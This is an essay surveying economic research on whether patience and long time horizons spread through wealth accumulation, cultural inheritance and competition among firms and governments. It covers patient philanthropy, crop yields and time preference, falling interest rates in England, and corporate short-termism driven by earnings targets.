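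Suppose the only thing to trade is a bond that pays $1 next year. A patient investor with a discount factor of 0.98 and a steady income values it at $0.98. An impatient one has a factor of 0.95 and an income that each year either rises by a quarter or falls by a fifth, with equal chances. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1.25 times as much to her after a fall and 0.8 times as much after a rise, so the bond is worth

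0.95 × (1.25 + 0.8)/2 = $0.974

She would therefore borrow from the patient investor by selling bonds, and gradually sink into debt. But if she wrongly thinks her income has a 51.5% chance of falling, the bond is worth $0.98 to her as well, so the two never trade and she keeps her income forever. Her pessimism has the same effect on her saving as more patience would. If she could also buy insurance against a fall in income, the two would trade, and her impatience and her mistake would eventually ruin her.

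Mistaken investors may not only survive but come to dominate. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices* cites numerical examples of incomplete markets in which less informed investors do so.

New arrivals can also prevent the most patient people from owning all the capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model a growing population in which each newcomer starts with no wealth. Some of these economies settle into the state Ramsey described, while in others less patient people keep some of the capital. This is probably because even patient newcomers have to build up their savings from nothing, which keeps capital per person lower and the return on it higher, perhaps high enough for less patient people to save too. They also find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each move an economy out of Ramsey's state.

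Death is a more familiar obstacle to patient investors accumulating all the wealth. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models an economy in which some people die in each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. Patient people are still richer on average, but nobody ends up with everything. If a patient owner has a discount factor of 0.98 and an impatient neighbour has one of 0.95, the owner's wealth grows two and a half times relative to the neighbour's in thirty years. If the owner's heir is impatient and the neighbour's is patient, the next thirty years undo the gain. Heirs receive the wealth intact but may not inherit the patience that produced it, and the same copying problem limits the spread of long views.

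Much inherited wealth may not reflect concern for heirs. Trammell cites an estimate that about half of bequeathed wealth is left over because people died sooner than they had planned for.

### Why nobody has bought up the future

Some evidence suggests that patience builds wealth in practice. *Cross-country variation in patience* (title shortened), a study of national surveys and foreign wealth, finds that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting surpluses with the rest of the world and so build up foreign assets. This agrees with the theory, though other differences between countries might explain part of the pattern.

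However, no country, church or family has come close to owning everything. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why nobody has used high returns to buy future influence cheaply. According to Scott Alexander's *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, Hanson has said in a talk that returns have exceeded growth for 3,000 years. In a passage quoted in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, he calculates that a return of 2% a year for 12,000 years would multiply an investment by 10¹⁰⁰, even after allowing for a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody receives it. No investment could grow that much, because long before then the fund would own most of the economy, after which it could grow no faster than the economy.

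High returns also make people look more impatient than they are. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later, so they need a higher return to make saving worthwhile. With logarithmic utility, the return equals the discount rate plus the growth rate. A return of 5% and growth of 3% then imply a discount rate of only 2%, close to the rate Rogers derived for genes. A perfectly patient fund would still grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's wealth.

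Part of the return is payment for risk. *AGI and the EMH* reports that long-term US government bonds yielded 1.6% after inflation at the end of 2022 and averaged 0.7% over that year, both below ordinary rates of economic growth. To outgrow the economy, a fund would have had to hold something riskier, such as shares, and might have lost heavily along the way.

A fund that began with a millionth of the world's wealth and earned 5% a year, while other wealth grew by 3%, would take about 700 years to own half of all wealth. Few organisations have kept to any policy for that long, and those that grow rich attract rulers who want their money. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody seizes the whole fund. If it escapes for 200 years, its share will have grown 47-fold, but the chance of escaping that long is only 1 in 57. Taken together, many such funds would therefore slowly lose share.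 Defenders and critics of perpetual charities debate this hazard in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, with the seizure of Church property as one example.

Taxes can have the same effect. A 40% tax on investment income turns a 5% return into 3%. The law also restricts how people can control their property after death. Trammell notes that most Western countries abolished the fee tail, which kept land within a family line, one to two centuries ago. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 5% and spends 5% does not grow, so in an economy growing by 3% a year, its share of total wealth halves every 23 years. Trammell adds that foundations can largely get around this requirement. He also notes that it is now somewhat easier to set up complex family trusts, which pass on wealth without letting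 heirs spend it quickly.

Benjamin Franklin made the best-known attempt to overcome these obstacles, leaving money to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for 200 years. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* calls his attempt a "partial success" and a similar one by the twentieth-century lawyer Jonathan Holdeen a "comical failure", but warns that there are too few such cases to support a conclusion. Hanson used to cite Franklin, but in *If More Now, Less Later* he says the example distracted from his point that people who want to give more can simply invest until they die. Waiting longer brings more tax problems and makes it harder to ensure that others spend the money as the donor wished.

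University endowments have lasted better. Trammell reports Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with initial size, perhaps because large funds can afford better managers. Initial wealth may therefore explain their growth as much as patience does. Endowments also exist to support universities, so they spend money that a pure investor would reinvest, and they grow more slowly as a result.

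### Investing now and giving later

Some philanthropists hope to solve this problem by saving first and spending much later. The 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* (2020) gives the basic arithmetic, in which $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes $17 million after 200 years. Founders Pledge now runs a fund for donors who want to give this way.

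*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders with different discount rates who support the same cause. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything early on while the patient one only invests, and later they switch roles. The impatient funder gains from moving first because it can spend freely, knowing that the patient one will pay for later needs. A small patient funder also gains, because its money would add little to what others are already spending but could matter a great deal after the others' money has run out. Trammell considers the extreme possibility that such a funder should invest for centuries, until it holds a substantial share of the world's wealth.

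Yarrow Bouchard objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) that poor people could do the investing themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion now and they put it in a share index that grew by 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century. Few people in need would do that, which suggests that they value the money more today. Hanson would answer that the comparison should include people who will need help in a hundred years, because a donor who cares about them equally can give them far more by waiting. That is true only if the money reaches them, so the risks of seizure and unfaithful trustees matter here too.

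Trammell thinks that patience could become much more powerful if machines replace human labour. At present, saving by the rich raises wages, because extra machines make workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, capital could keep accumulating without raising wages, and its share of income would rise towards 100%. Almost everything would eventually belong to the people who started richest, saved most, invested roughly according to the Kelly rule and found ways to bind their heirs to the same policy. An heir who spent the family fortune could never earn it back by working. Trammell also expects AI agents to commit to a policy more easily than people do, which would remove much of the copying problem.

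In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht considers one assumption behind this forecast extreme. For capital income to dwarf wages, the return on capital would have to stay above depreciation plus the return savers require for delaying consumption, no matter how much capital there was. In Ramsey's economy, the return instead falls until the most patient household stops saving, and workers keep their wages.

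Governments could also intervene. Trammell favours a steeply progressive tax on capital but expects countries to struggle to agree on one, because investors can move new machines to wherever taxes are low. If governments permanently capped inequality, people could no longer gain a growing share of the world's wealth by saving more than others. Trammell suggests that the future could then belong to whoever had the most children.

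## How patience spreads between cultures

Patience can be passed on separately from wealth and without any genetic change, because people can learn it from parents, teachers and neighbours. Habits can spread this way much faster than genes can, so if competition has lengthened anyone's time horizon within recorded history, customs are a good place to look for evidence.

### Inheriting, copying and adjusting

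A family that saves can teach its children to save, but this only maintains the habit. The habit spreads if savers raise more surviving children than other people do, or if they also teach other people's children.

Imitation can spread patience within a generation, because a poor farmer can copy a rich neighbour. But the farmer sees how the neighbour lives, not what produced the wealth. An impatient investor can outspend an equally rich but more patient one for decades, so anyone who copied the one who seemed to live better would pick up impatience.

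Migrants take their habits to new places, and conquerors may replace the people already there. Both bring their whole way of life with them, so patience can spread because patient people also have better crops or weapons.

People also become more patient because their circumstances improve, which is not selection. Suppose 20 of a village's 100 farmers discount the future at 4% a year and the other 80 at 10%, so the average is 8.8%. If the patient farmers have three children each and the others have two, and every child has the same rate as their parents, the next generation's average is 8.4%. Selection has lowered the average even though no family has changed its habits. If instead a new court makes loans safer and everyone's rate falls by one percentage point, the average drops to 7.8% without selection.

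If the court later closed, the farmers would probably go back to their old rates, whereas inherited patience should outlast the conditions that produced it. Economists therefore compare migrants' children who grow up in the same country but whose parents came from different ones. A lasting difference between them is evidence of inheritance, but it doesn't prove selection, because a habit that a whole region learned together and then taught to its children would last just as well.

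### Crops that rewarded waiting

The most detailed evidence on inherited patience comes from Galor and Özak's *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016). They propose that people became more patient where crops had high yields, and that the descendants of those people are still more patient.

In their model, adults work for two periods. They can hunt, gather or herd for an income of R₀ in each period, or plant crops, live on an income of 1 in the first period and harvest R₁ in the second. With logarithmic utility, an adult with discount factor β plants if β ln R₁ is greater than (1 + β) ln R₀, which means that β must exceed

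ln R₀ / (ln R₁ − ln R₀)

If R₀ is 2 and R₁ is 5, only people with a discount factor above 0.76 plant. People spend a fixed share of their second-period income on raising children, so planters have two and a half times as many children as everyone else and soon make up almost the whole population. Planters also become more patient after a good harvest, and they pass this extra patience on to their children.

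In this model, the prediction that high yields lead to patience comes from learning rather than selection. If R₁ rises to 8, the threshold falls to 0.5, so less patient people start planting too, and all planters have the same number of children however patient they are. Without learning, people in a region with better crops would therefore end up less patient than people in a region with worse ones. Galor and Özak point out that selection would play a larger part if there were several ways of planting, because the most patient people would choose the most productive one and come to dominate.

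To test the prediction, they estimated how many calories each patch of land could produce with simple rain-fed farming and the best crop available there before 1500. They used potential yields because actual yields might depend on how patient the farmers were. They then compared the national averages, which ranged from 0.5 to 18 million kilocalories per hectare per year, with an index of long-term orientation. The index, which the psychologist Geert Hofstede first built from interviews with IBM employees, scores countries from 0 to 100 on how much their cultures value thrift, perseverance and future rewards.

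Countries with higher potential crop yields scored higher on the index. But good farmland could be correlated with patience for many reasons, and patient people might have moved to it. Galor and Özak therefore used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500. The exchange raised a place's potential yield only if one of the new crops could yield more than the best crop it already had, which is unlikely to have depended on how patient its people were.

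The table shows how much patience rises with a one-standard-deviation increase in yield. In every row except the Old World one, yield is measured in the places people's ancestors or parents came from.

| Group | Measure | Yield before 1500 | Gain in yield after 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 countries | Index, 0–100 | 10.6 points | 9.9 points |
| 72 Old World countries | Index, 0–100 | 15.2 points | 10.5 points |
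| 217,953 people in a world survey | Chance of naming thrift as an important quality for children | 4.3 percentage points | 4.1 percentage points |
| 2,584 people in Europe with at least one foreign-born parent | Planning for the future, 0–100 | 2.7 points | 0.7 points, not clearly different from zero |
| 568 people in Europe whose parents came from the same foreign country | Planning for the future, 0–100 | 5.7 points | 2.1 points, not clearly different from zero |

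Migration of patient people to good land cannot easily explain the Old World result, because few people moved there from other continents after 1500. Genetic change is also an unlikely explanation for the effect of the new crops, because it had only 18 to 25 generations to happen. When Galor and Özak included crop yields both where people live now and where their ancestors lived in their analysis, only the ancestral yields before 1500 clearly predicted patience. People seem to have taken their patience with them when they moved, though this comparison does not separate peaceful migration from conquest.

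The pattern also appears in people's behaviour. Among children of migrants to the United States, those whose parents came from a country with a one-standard-deviation higher crop yield were 10 to 14 percentage points less likely ever to have smoked. In Europe, migrants' children were more likely to save for old age if their parents' country had gained more from the new crops, though those gains had no clear effect on whether they said they planned ahead.

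Other results fit less well. Within countries, the effect on individuals is about a tenth as large as it is across countries. Galor and Özak attribute this to people moving between regions, which makes it hard to know where their ancestors farmed. When they compare the averages of regions within the same country, the effect shrinks less, but still by more than half.

Countries with a longer history of farming also tend to be less patient. An extra 2,350 years or so goes with a score about 6.5 points lower, or a less certain 4.3 points lower after adjusting for ancestry. If farming selects for patience, the score should rise instead. Galor and Özak think the process had probably ended almost everywhere long ago, which would explain why extra millennia don't raise the score but not why they lower it. They also suggest that early states taxed harvests and so made planting less rewarding. That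 is plausible, but it would mean that farming could discourage patience as well as encourage it.

The study gives good evidence that patience is passed down through culture and weaker evidence that patient families or societies displaced others. It also suggests that patience can change noticeably within a few centuries, so Hanson's slow-learning cultures may not need to be slower than that.

### Patience and national income

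*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Preferences varied widely between countries and even more within them. Interviewers measured patience mainly with five hypothetical choices between money today and more money in 12 months. They also asked people to rate how willing they were to give something up now for a greater benefit later.

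*Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) compared these answers with income. Average patience alone accounts for 39% of the variation across countries in the logarithm of income per person. More patient countries also save more, have more schooling and employ more researchers.

Patience is much less strongly associated with income within countries than between them. Sunde and colleagues measure patience in units of its standard deviation across individuals. Between countries, one standard deviation more patience goes with 5.6 times the income, after controlling for geography and other background factors. Within a country, it goes with only 19% more income across regions and 5% more across individuals. National averages rarely differ by a full standard deviation, and a more typical gap of 0.37 standard deviations goes with nearly twice the income.

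Noisy answers explain part of the contrast, since individual errors cancel out in a national average. But noise could explain all of it only if the same person's answers on two occasions were almost unrelated, and other studies have found a correlation of nearly 0.6 between them. Sunde and colleagues suggest that a patient population makes everyone in it more productive. Even someone who never saved or studied earns more in a country with many good schools and machines.

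If most of the benefit of patience goes to other people, a patient person gains little on an impatient neighbour, so selection for patience within a country would be weak. Competition between countries could select for it more strongly, but only if rich countries spread at the expense of poor ones. Today, people in rich countries tend to have fewer children. Patience could still spread if poor countries copied rich ones.

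Income might also cause patience, or something else might cause both. Sunde and colleagues found no correlation between patience and oil production, which makes countries rich whatever their people are like. This counts against the idea that money alone makes people patient. But oil wealth does not necessarily bring reliable courts or honest officials, which give people a good reason to wait for a promised payment. When Sunde and colleagues controlled for property rights and democracy, the estimated effect of patience on income fell by more than half, from 1.84 to 0.77 on a logarithmic scale.

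That drop has two possible explanations. Good institutions may make people more willing to wait, so that part of the correlation reflects people adjusting to their circumstances. Or patient people may build better institutions, so that controlling for institutions removes part of patience's effect. Sunde and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. *World Savings Day on October 30*, an ECONtribute press release about the research, lists political stability, education and free competition as possible sources of patience, and all of these can change without one culture replacing another.

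### Falling interest rates in England

The economic historian Gregory Clark (2009), in *The Domestication of Man*, makes the boldest claim that selection has made people more patient. He argues that patient people had more surviving children, and he uses interest rates to measure average patience. Land in medieval England typically returned 10% a year or more, and this had fallen to 4% by the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Older societies had even higher rates, such as 20% to 25% on silver loans in Sumer.

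Clark's evidence that the rich had more descendants is strong. The average man in England before 1800 had two surviving children, while rich men typically had four. Clark also traced rare surnames from around 1600 to the census of 1851. By then, the surnames of the richest men who left wills had a median of 67 bearers in south-east England, compared with 9 for the surnames of men whom the Essex courts had charged with crimes. Since the economy hardly grew, many children of the rich had to do humbler work, and Clark thinks they took their habits with them.

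He has much less evidence that these habits included patience or that children inherited them. He assumes that economic success comes mainly from traits such as patience and hard work. Fathers' and sons' wealth had a correlation of more than 0.6. If the traits pass down at that rate, their average level would rise by almost 7% per generation.

But sons of rich men also inherited land, schooling and connections. Clark replies that sons with many siblings still tended to die rich, though each received a smaller share of the estate. That reply works for land, but a father's friends and reputation can help six sons almost as much as one. Parents' and children's personality scores correlate at only about 0.1. With that correlation, the traits would increase by about 1.2% per generation, or about a quarter over the 20 generations between 1300 and 1800, instead of more than doubling.

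It is also unclear whether the traits would pass down through genes or upbringing. In PBS's *a genetic explanation of economic success*, an interviewer asked Clark about the genes involved. He said this was well beyond his competence but that nothing ruled out a genetic difference, which is not evidence that one exists.

Interest rates are also an imperfect measure of patience. They include payment for risk, so better courts and safer property can lower them while patience stays the same. If medieval landowners faced a 6% chance each year of losing their land, removing that risk would account for the entire fall from 10% to 4%. But that would mean losing the land about once every 17 years, which seems too often. A 2% risk is more plausible and would account for a third of the fall.

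Clark's account of the Mikea of Madagascar has a similar problem. They get 74,000 kilocalories from an hour's work growing maize and 1,800 from an hour's foraging, but they forage for most of their food. Clark infers that they are extraordinarily impatient. However, they may also be unsure of the harvest, and they have to eat while the maize grows.

Average inflation-adjusted interest rates around the world fell from 11% or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2% or 3% today, so the cause was probably not peculiar to England. In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, Stefanski and Trew (2024) use a model to defend a version of Clark's idea and conclude that selection alone is the key to the decline. In the model, families differ in patience about as much as people do in the global survey, and patient families have more children because children are a form of saving.

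In the 2022 version of the paper, Stefanski and Trew found that this process could produce 97% to 116% of the fall when they compared only the first and last dates, and 53% to 69% on two other measures. They also argue that changes in risk do not fit the long decline, and that life expectancy hardly rose before the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain most of the decline. The model also reproduces the gradual rise in English investment up to about 1800, although they did not design it to do so.

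These figures show that selection could have been fast enough if children inherit patience perfectly. Stefanski and Trew argue that random copying errors would speed selection up, because the children who happened to be more patient would multiply. Errors that pull children back towards the average would slow it down, but Stefanski and Trew did not work out by how much. Christiano thinks values do drift back this way, and even a modest lapse rate can stop a long view from reaching a majority. Until someone measures how far the children of patient parents fall back towards the average, the decline in interest rates is weak evidence for selection.

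### Months and years, not centuries

Even if these studies are all right, they measure patience over fairly short delays. Crops in Galor and Özak's data took an average of 134 days to mature. The global survey asks about money in 12 months, and its correlation with national income comes almost entirely from that question, not from people's general ratings of their willingness to wait. Someone could wait a year for a larger payment and not care what happens after their death. The answers may be some evidence of how people save for retirement, but they are weak evidence of concern for later generations.

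The longest wait in Galor and Özak's examples is for balsamic vinegar, which takes 12 to 25 years to make and comes from the Italian region with the highest potential crop yield. Land lasts much longer, but its price depends mostly on the near future. If a field pays a steady rent and buyers want a return of 10% a year, half of its price pays for the first seven years of rent. At 4%, half pays for the first 18 years, and only 2% pays for rent more than a century away.

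## Whether competition lengthens the horizons of firms and governments

Firms and governments can outlast everyone who works for them, so they could carry out plans that no single person would live to finish. Firms lose customers to competitors and go bankrupt, and states have lost wars and territory to rivals. This competition will lengthen their horizons only if successful organisations pass on what made them succeed, and if planning ahead helps them soon enough to affect which ones succeed.

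### What a successful organisation passes on

A firm spreads by growing, buying other firms or attracting imitators. It keeps its property, contracts and written rules as it grows, but its judgement about the future depends mostly on staff who later leave. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) analyses data on large American companies, where about 12% of chief executives and finance chiefs leave each year. At that rate, an executive who starts a project has a 27% chance of still being at the company ten years later.

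Imitators can also easily copy the wrong thing. Suppose a drug company begins a research programme under one chief executive, and the resulting drug earns its first profits twelve years later under another, who has been cutting research. Rivals who want the same success will probably study the second executive. The longer the gap between a decision and its result, the more often this will happen.

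States once spread by conquest. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson describes empires as selected for their ability to conquer neighbouring regions and make the residents more like themselves. Conquest is now rare, and the ways of successful states spread mostly because other states copy them. The politicians who started a successful policy have often left office before anyone can tell that it worked.

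Firms can copy written rules more accurately than they can copy judgement. One firm can adopt another's pay contract word for word, for example. So if competition lengthens firms' horizons, it may do so by spreading incentives that make ordinary managers look further ahead.

### Why managers inflate earnings when nobody is fooled

A stock market should give firms an incentive to invest for the long term. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they should rise as soon as a firm makes a good long-term investment. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that traders can therefore profit from a factory's modernisation without holding the shares until it pays off. A manager who owns shares and plans to retire next year should want the modernisation too.

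Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed how firms can be short-sighted even when investors are perfectly rational. In his model, a firm's natural earnings are partly lasting and partly due to luck, and investors see only reported earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by an amount b, for example by spending less time on clients, but this reduces next year's earnings by c(b). The first dollar added this year reduces next year's earnings by 1 + r dollars, where r is the firm's discount rate, and each further dollar reduces them by more. The firm is worth most when b is zero, but investors can't observe b.

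The manager sells a fraction π of her shares each year at the market price. Stein notes that π can also stand for the chance that a takeover forces her to sell. When reported earnings rise by a dollar, investors raise their forecast for every future year by α₀ dollars, which raises the firm's market value by α₀/r. She goes on borrowing from next year until the cost of the last dollar is

c′(b) = (1 + r)(1 + πα₀/r)/(1 − π)

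If she never sells, π is zero and the cost is 1 + r, so she borrows nothing. At a discount rate of 10%, even modest sales change her behaviour a great deal.

| Fraction of shares sold each year (π) | Effect of this year's earnings on forecasts (α₀) | Return she requires from an investment that investors cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 27% |
| 10% | 0 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 47% |
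| 10% | 0.5 | 83% |

Investors know that managers inflate earnings and allow for it, but a manager who stops does worse. Suppose α₀ is 0.2 and investors expect her to add $10 million to earnings, but she adds nothing. Investors cannot distinguish her restraint from bad business, so they lower their valuation of the firm by 0.2 × 10/0.1, or $20 million. The firm will report better earnings next year, but until then a buyer could take it over for less than it is worth. Competition for control of firms could therefore remove the managers who look furthest ahead.

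Stein compares earnings inflation to a prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would be better off if no manager inflated earnings and no investor expected it, but each manager would then gain by inflating them.

Stein's model predicts more pressure to cut investments that outsiders cannot see, such as good service or low prices that win customers, than to cut visible ones such as a new factory. It also predicts less pressure on start-ups, because their present earnings reveal little about their future. Stein adds that a rise in share prices when firms announce investments does not show that managers invest enough, because prices would also rise if managers accepted only exceptionally profitable projects and turned down other worthwhile ones.

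### What firms do to meet their targets

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives at 401 firms what they would do if about to miss an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if it meant a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% said they would change accounting assumptions. The survey followed the Enron scandal, which had made executives wary of anything that looked like false accounting.

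The executives also considered a project that would return 16% when the firm's capital cost 12%. It was clearly worth doing, but it would reduce this year's earnings by 10 cents a share. The table shows how likely, on average, they thought they would be to go ahead.

| Firm's position | Listed firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Would still meet analysts' forecast | 80% | 79% |
| Project would cause a miss of 10 cents | 59% | 63% |
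| Already missing by 10 cents | 55% | 53% |
| Already missing by 50 cents | 52% | 46% |

We would expect the fall from 80% to 59% if targets put pressure on managers. It is harder to explain why managers were no keener on the project once the target was out of reach. Private firms have no share price to protect, yet their executives gave much the same answers. Graham and colleagues found that executives at private firms worried more about breaching their loan terms, so lenders may exert similar pressure.

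This survey's most quoted figure, 78%, is the share of executives who would give up some value for smoother earnings, not the share who would reject a good project to meet a target. Only about one in ten of the executives approached replied, and they may not act as they said they would.

Terry compared the behavior of firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts with that of firms that just missed them. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at firms that just met the forecasts, and growth in new patents over the next four years was 23% lower. Growth in spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ. Investors can see such spending more easily than research spending, and accounting rules spread its cost over several years, so cutting it does little for this year's profit.

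Managers had reason to care about meeting forecasts. Those who just met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those who just missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year. These differences are better read as signs that firms cut research to meet forecasts. Terry does not treat them as effects of meeting a forecast, because firms that make such cuts end up in the group that just met it.

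Prices show a similar pattern. *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism* (Errico, Lavia and Pollio, 2023) found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew 0.8% more at firms that just met forecasts. This suggests that some firms made one of the hidden sacrifices Stein had in mind, raising prices to reach the target at the risk of losing customers later.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industry. Private firms invested 6.8% of their assets a year and listed firms 3.7%. When sales growth rose, private firms increased their investment by more than four times as much as listed firms did.

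Two further results suggest that listed firms respond less to new opportunities than private firms because of the stock market, rather than because private owners invest too much. In industries where share prices did not react to earnings news, listed and private firms responded equally. Firms that went public without raising new money became less responsive afterwards, even though only their ownership had changed.

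The result does not hold for the largest tenth of listed firms, which responded more strongly than private firms. The data also leave out research spending. Asker and colleagues cite a study of natural gas producers in which listed firms reacted more to gas prices than private firms did, so the pattern varies by industry.

If managers neglect results that arrive after they leave, those closest to retirement should neglect them most. The evidence is mixed. Asker and colleagues cite a finding that chief executives cut research as retirement approaches. But in the survey of finance executives, 46% of firms with older chief executives would delay a project to meet a target, compared with 59% of firms with younger ones.

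### Whether short targets harm the firm

If earnings targets lead firms to reject good projects, boards that ignored the targets should do better. Terry proposes a reason boards keep them. In his model, managers enjoy running large research departments and would spend too much on them. The board cannot tell which spending is wasteful, so it penalises managers who miss their profit targets. The penalty also stops some useful research, but it raises the firm's value by a net 1% or so.

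The economy still loses, because other firms learn from research they did not pay for. Terry estimates that targets slow American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, which would leave output about 5% lower after a century. The estimate is sensitive to the details of the model, and an earlier draft (Terry 2017) put the slowdown at 0.1 points.

On this account, earnings targets are not short-termist from the firm's point of view, and competition between firms would preserve them. The conclusion depends on managers wanting to spend too much on research. If managers mainly want to impress investors, as in Stein's model, pressure to meet targets lowers the firm's value.

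Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, provide evidence that some managers focus too much on the short term. They studied 808 votes between 1997 and 2012 on shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results. Firms where such a proposal narrowly passed should be much like firms where it narrowly failed, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. On the day of the vote, narrow passage raised the share price by 1.14% relative to narrow failure. Firms that passed a proposal saw profits dip slightly in the following year and later rise, and they spent more on research and obtained more patents.

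The votes did not bind the boards, although long-term pay increased afterwards. Investors may also have welcomed management's defeat more than the longer horizon. *The Vote is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2010) found a similar gain of 1.3% when proposals about corporate governance in general narrowly passed, and it too found better performance later.

Terry's result and this one may describe different firms. Shareholders who propose long-term pay probably choose firms where they think managers neglect the future, while Terry's estimate averages over all kinds of firms.

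Either way, an advantage of about 1% would produce only weak selection. It is a one-time gain in value, not extra growth every year, so a good product or a lucky year would easily outweigh it. Rivals would also struggle to notice the effect of the vote at any one firm, because share prices in Flammer and Bansal's sample typically moved by about 2% on the day of the meeting for reasons unrelated to the wider market.

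### Why the wider economy looks healthy

Critics have accused American firms of short-termism since at least 1979. Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, argues that if they had been right, profits would already have fallen, because firms would be missing the returns on investments they had neglected to make. Instead, profits as a share of national income rose from the early 1980s and were near a postwar record when he wrote.

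Kaplan also looks for investors who might have profited from large firms' short-termism. Venture capital funds, which back young companies for five to ten years or more, could have taken up any good projects that large firms rejected. But investors committed a fairly steady 0.1% to 0.2% of the stock market's value to these funds each year, except during the internet boom and an earlier slump, and returns since the early 2000s were not unusually high. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies, are a possible exception, because they grew quickly and beat the stock market until the mid-2000s. But companies cut investment after earlier buyouts, so those returns may not have come from taking a longer view.

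Share prices are Kaplan's other evidence. In a simple model, the ratio of a share's price to its yearly earnings is

P/E = 1/(R − g)

where R is the return investors require and g is the growth they expect. In 2017 a measure of this ratio that smooths earnings over the business cycle stood at 28.7, against a historical median of 16.1. At 28.7, R − g is 3.5%, and about 70% of the price pays for earnings more than ten years away. At 16.1, R − g is 6.2% and the share is a little over half. Investors who cared only about the next few quarters would not pay such prices.

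The higher ratio is weaker evidence that firms were investing enough. R − g fell by 2.7 percentage points, and Kaplan accepts that interest rates after inflation may have fallen by about 3 points since the early 1980s. Lower rates could therefore account for the whole change without any improvement in expected growth. High profits are also ambiguous evidence, since firms can raise them for a time by charging existing customers more.

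Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, makes a similar case from investment figures. He notes that corporate research spending has risen faster than the economy (*Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact*, 2022). Spending on equipment and buildings has fallen, but it fell more sharply in other developed countries, including some without strong stock markets (Columbia University, *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture*, 2019). Something other than share prices probably caused the decline.

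These figures are strong evidence against the claim that short-termism is ruining the economy. But they would not reveal an effect as small as Terry's, which would lower output by less than 2% over 35 years.

Roe's argument also suggests how the average horizon in an economy could lengthen without any firm planning further ahead. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Stock Market Short-Termism’s Impact* reports that as cash leaves the large companies in the S&P 500, at least as much flows into smaller ones. If old firms pay out money they would have used badly and investors put it into start-ups, where Stein expects less pressure, the average lengthens as new firms replace old ones. Roe's *How Big Is the Problem of Stock-Market-Driven Short-Termism?* ranks Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Facebook as the most valuable American firms of 2020. All five invest heavily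 in research. Amazon, Alphabet and Facebook did not exist in 1979, yet by 2020 they had overtaken every older company on the list except Microsoft and Apple.

### Long projects that go wrong

Firms and governments start enormous projects despite pressure for quick results. Hanson reports that 8% of world output goes to projects that cost more than a billion dollars each. These usually take many years, run over budget and behind schedule, deliver less than promised and are not worth the money. He also cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, in whose experience big, slow projects consistently lost while quick experiments often brought big gains. The projects in these examples are both large and long, so the examples do not show whether size or duration causes the poor results.

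Overoptimistic forecasts are part of the problem. Rasmusen (1992) describes a survey of large American firms in which 80% of respondents thought investment proposals overstated future revenue. Of these, 37% blamed deliberate exaggeration and 36% blamed inexperience. Most respondents also believed decision-makers mark such forecasts down. This resembles Stein's trap, because decision-makers will mark down honest forecasts too.

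Even honest forecasts will disappoint if organisations choose the projects that look best. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and the forecast for each has a typical error of 20% in either direction. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 31% too high on average. If the projects take longer and the typical error rises to 40%, the highest forecast will be about 62% too high. Choosing between proposals therefore favours overestimates, and more strongly the further ahead the forecasts reach.

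A government that spends billions on a railway for the next generation may be patient and still plan badly. Competition should eventually remove firms that keep planning badly, but a government can cover its losses with taxes.

Governments also have nothing like a share price. A firm's shares can rise today because of profits expected in twenty years, and its managers benefit. A minister who repairs water pipes to last until 2080 gets no such reward. Voters notice the bill but can't easily see the pipes, and a minister who skips the repairs looks like a better manager until long after leaving office. Stein wrote about firms, but his reasoning seems to apply at least as well to governments.

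### Betting on the distant future

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson doubts that longer lives would lengthen people's horizons much, because even immortals could put the short run first. He blames weak accountability for many bad long-term plans, so he has more hope for prediction markets, which could let people judge a plan long before it succeeds or fails.

Suppose a city plans a reservoir, and people can trade a contract that pays $1 if the reservoir still meets demand in fifty years. If the price falls from 70 cents to 30 cents when the city publishes the plan, the plan's author will have to answer criticism that month.

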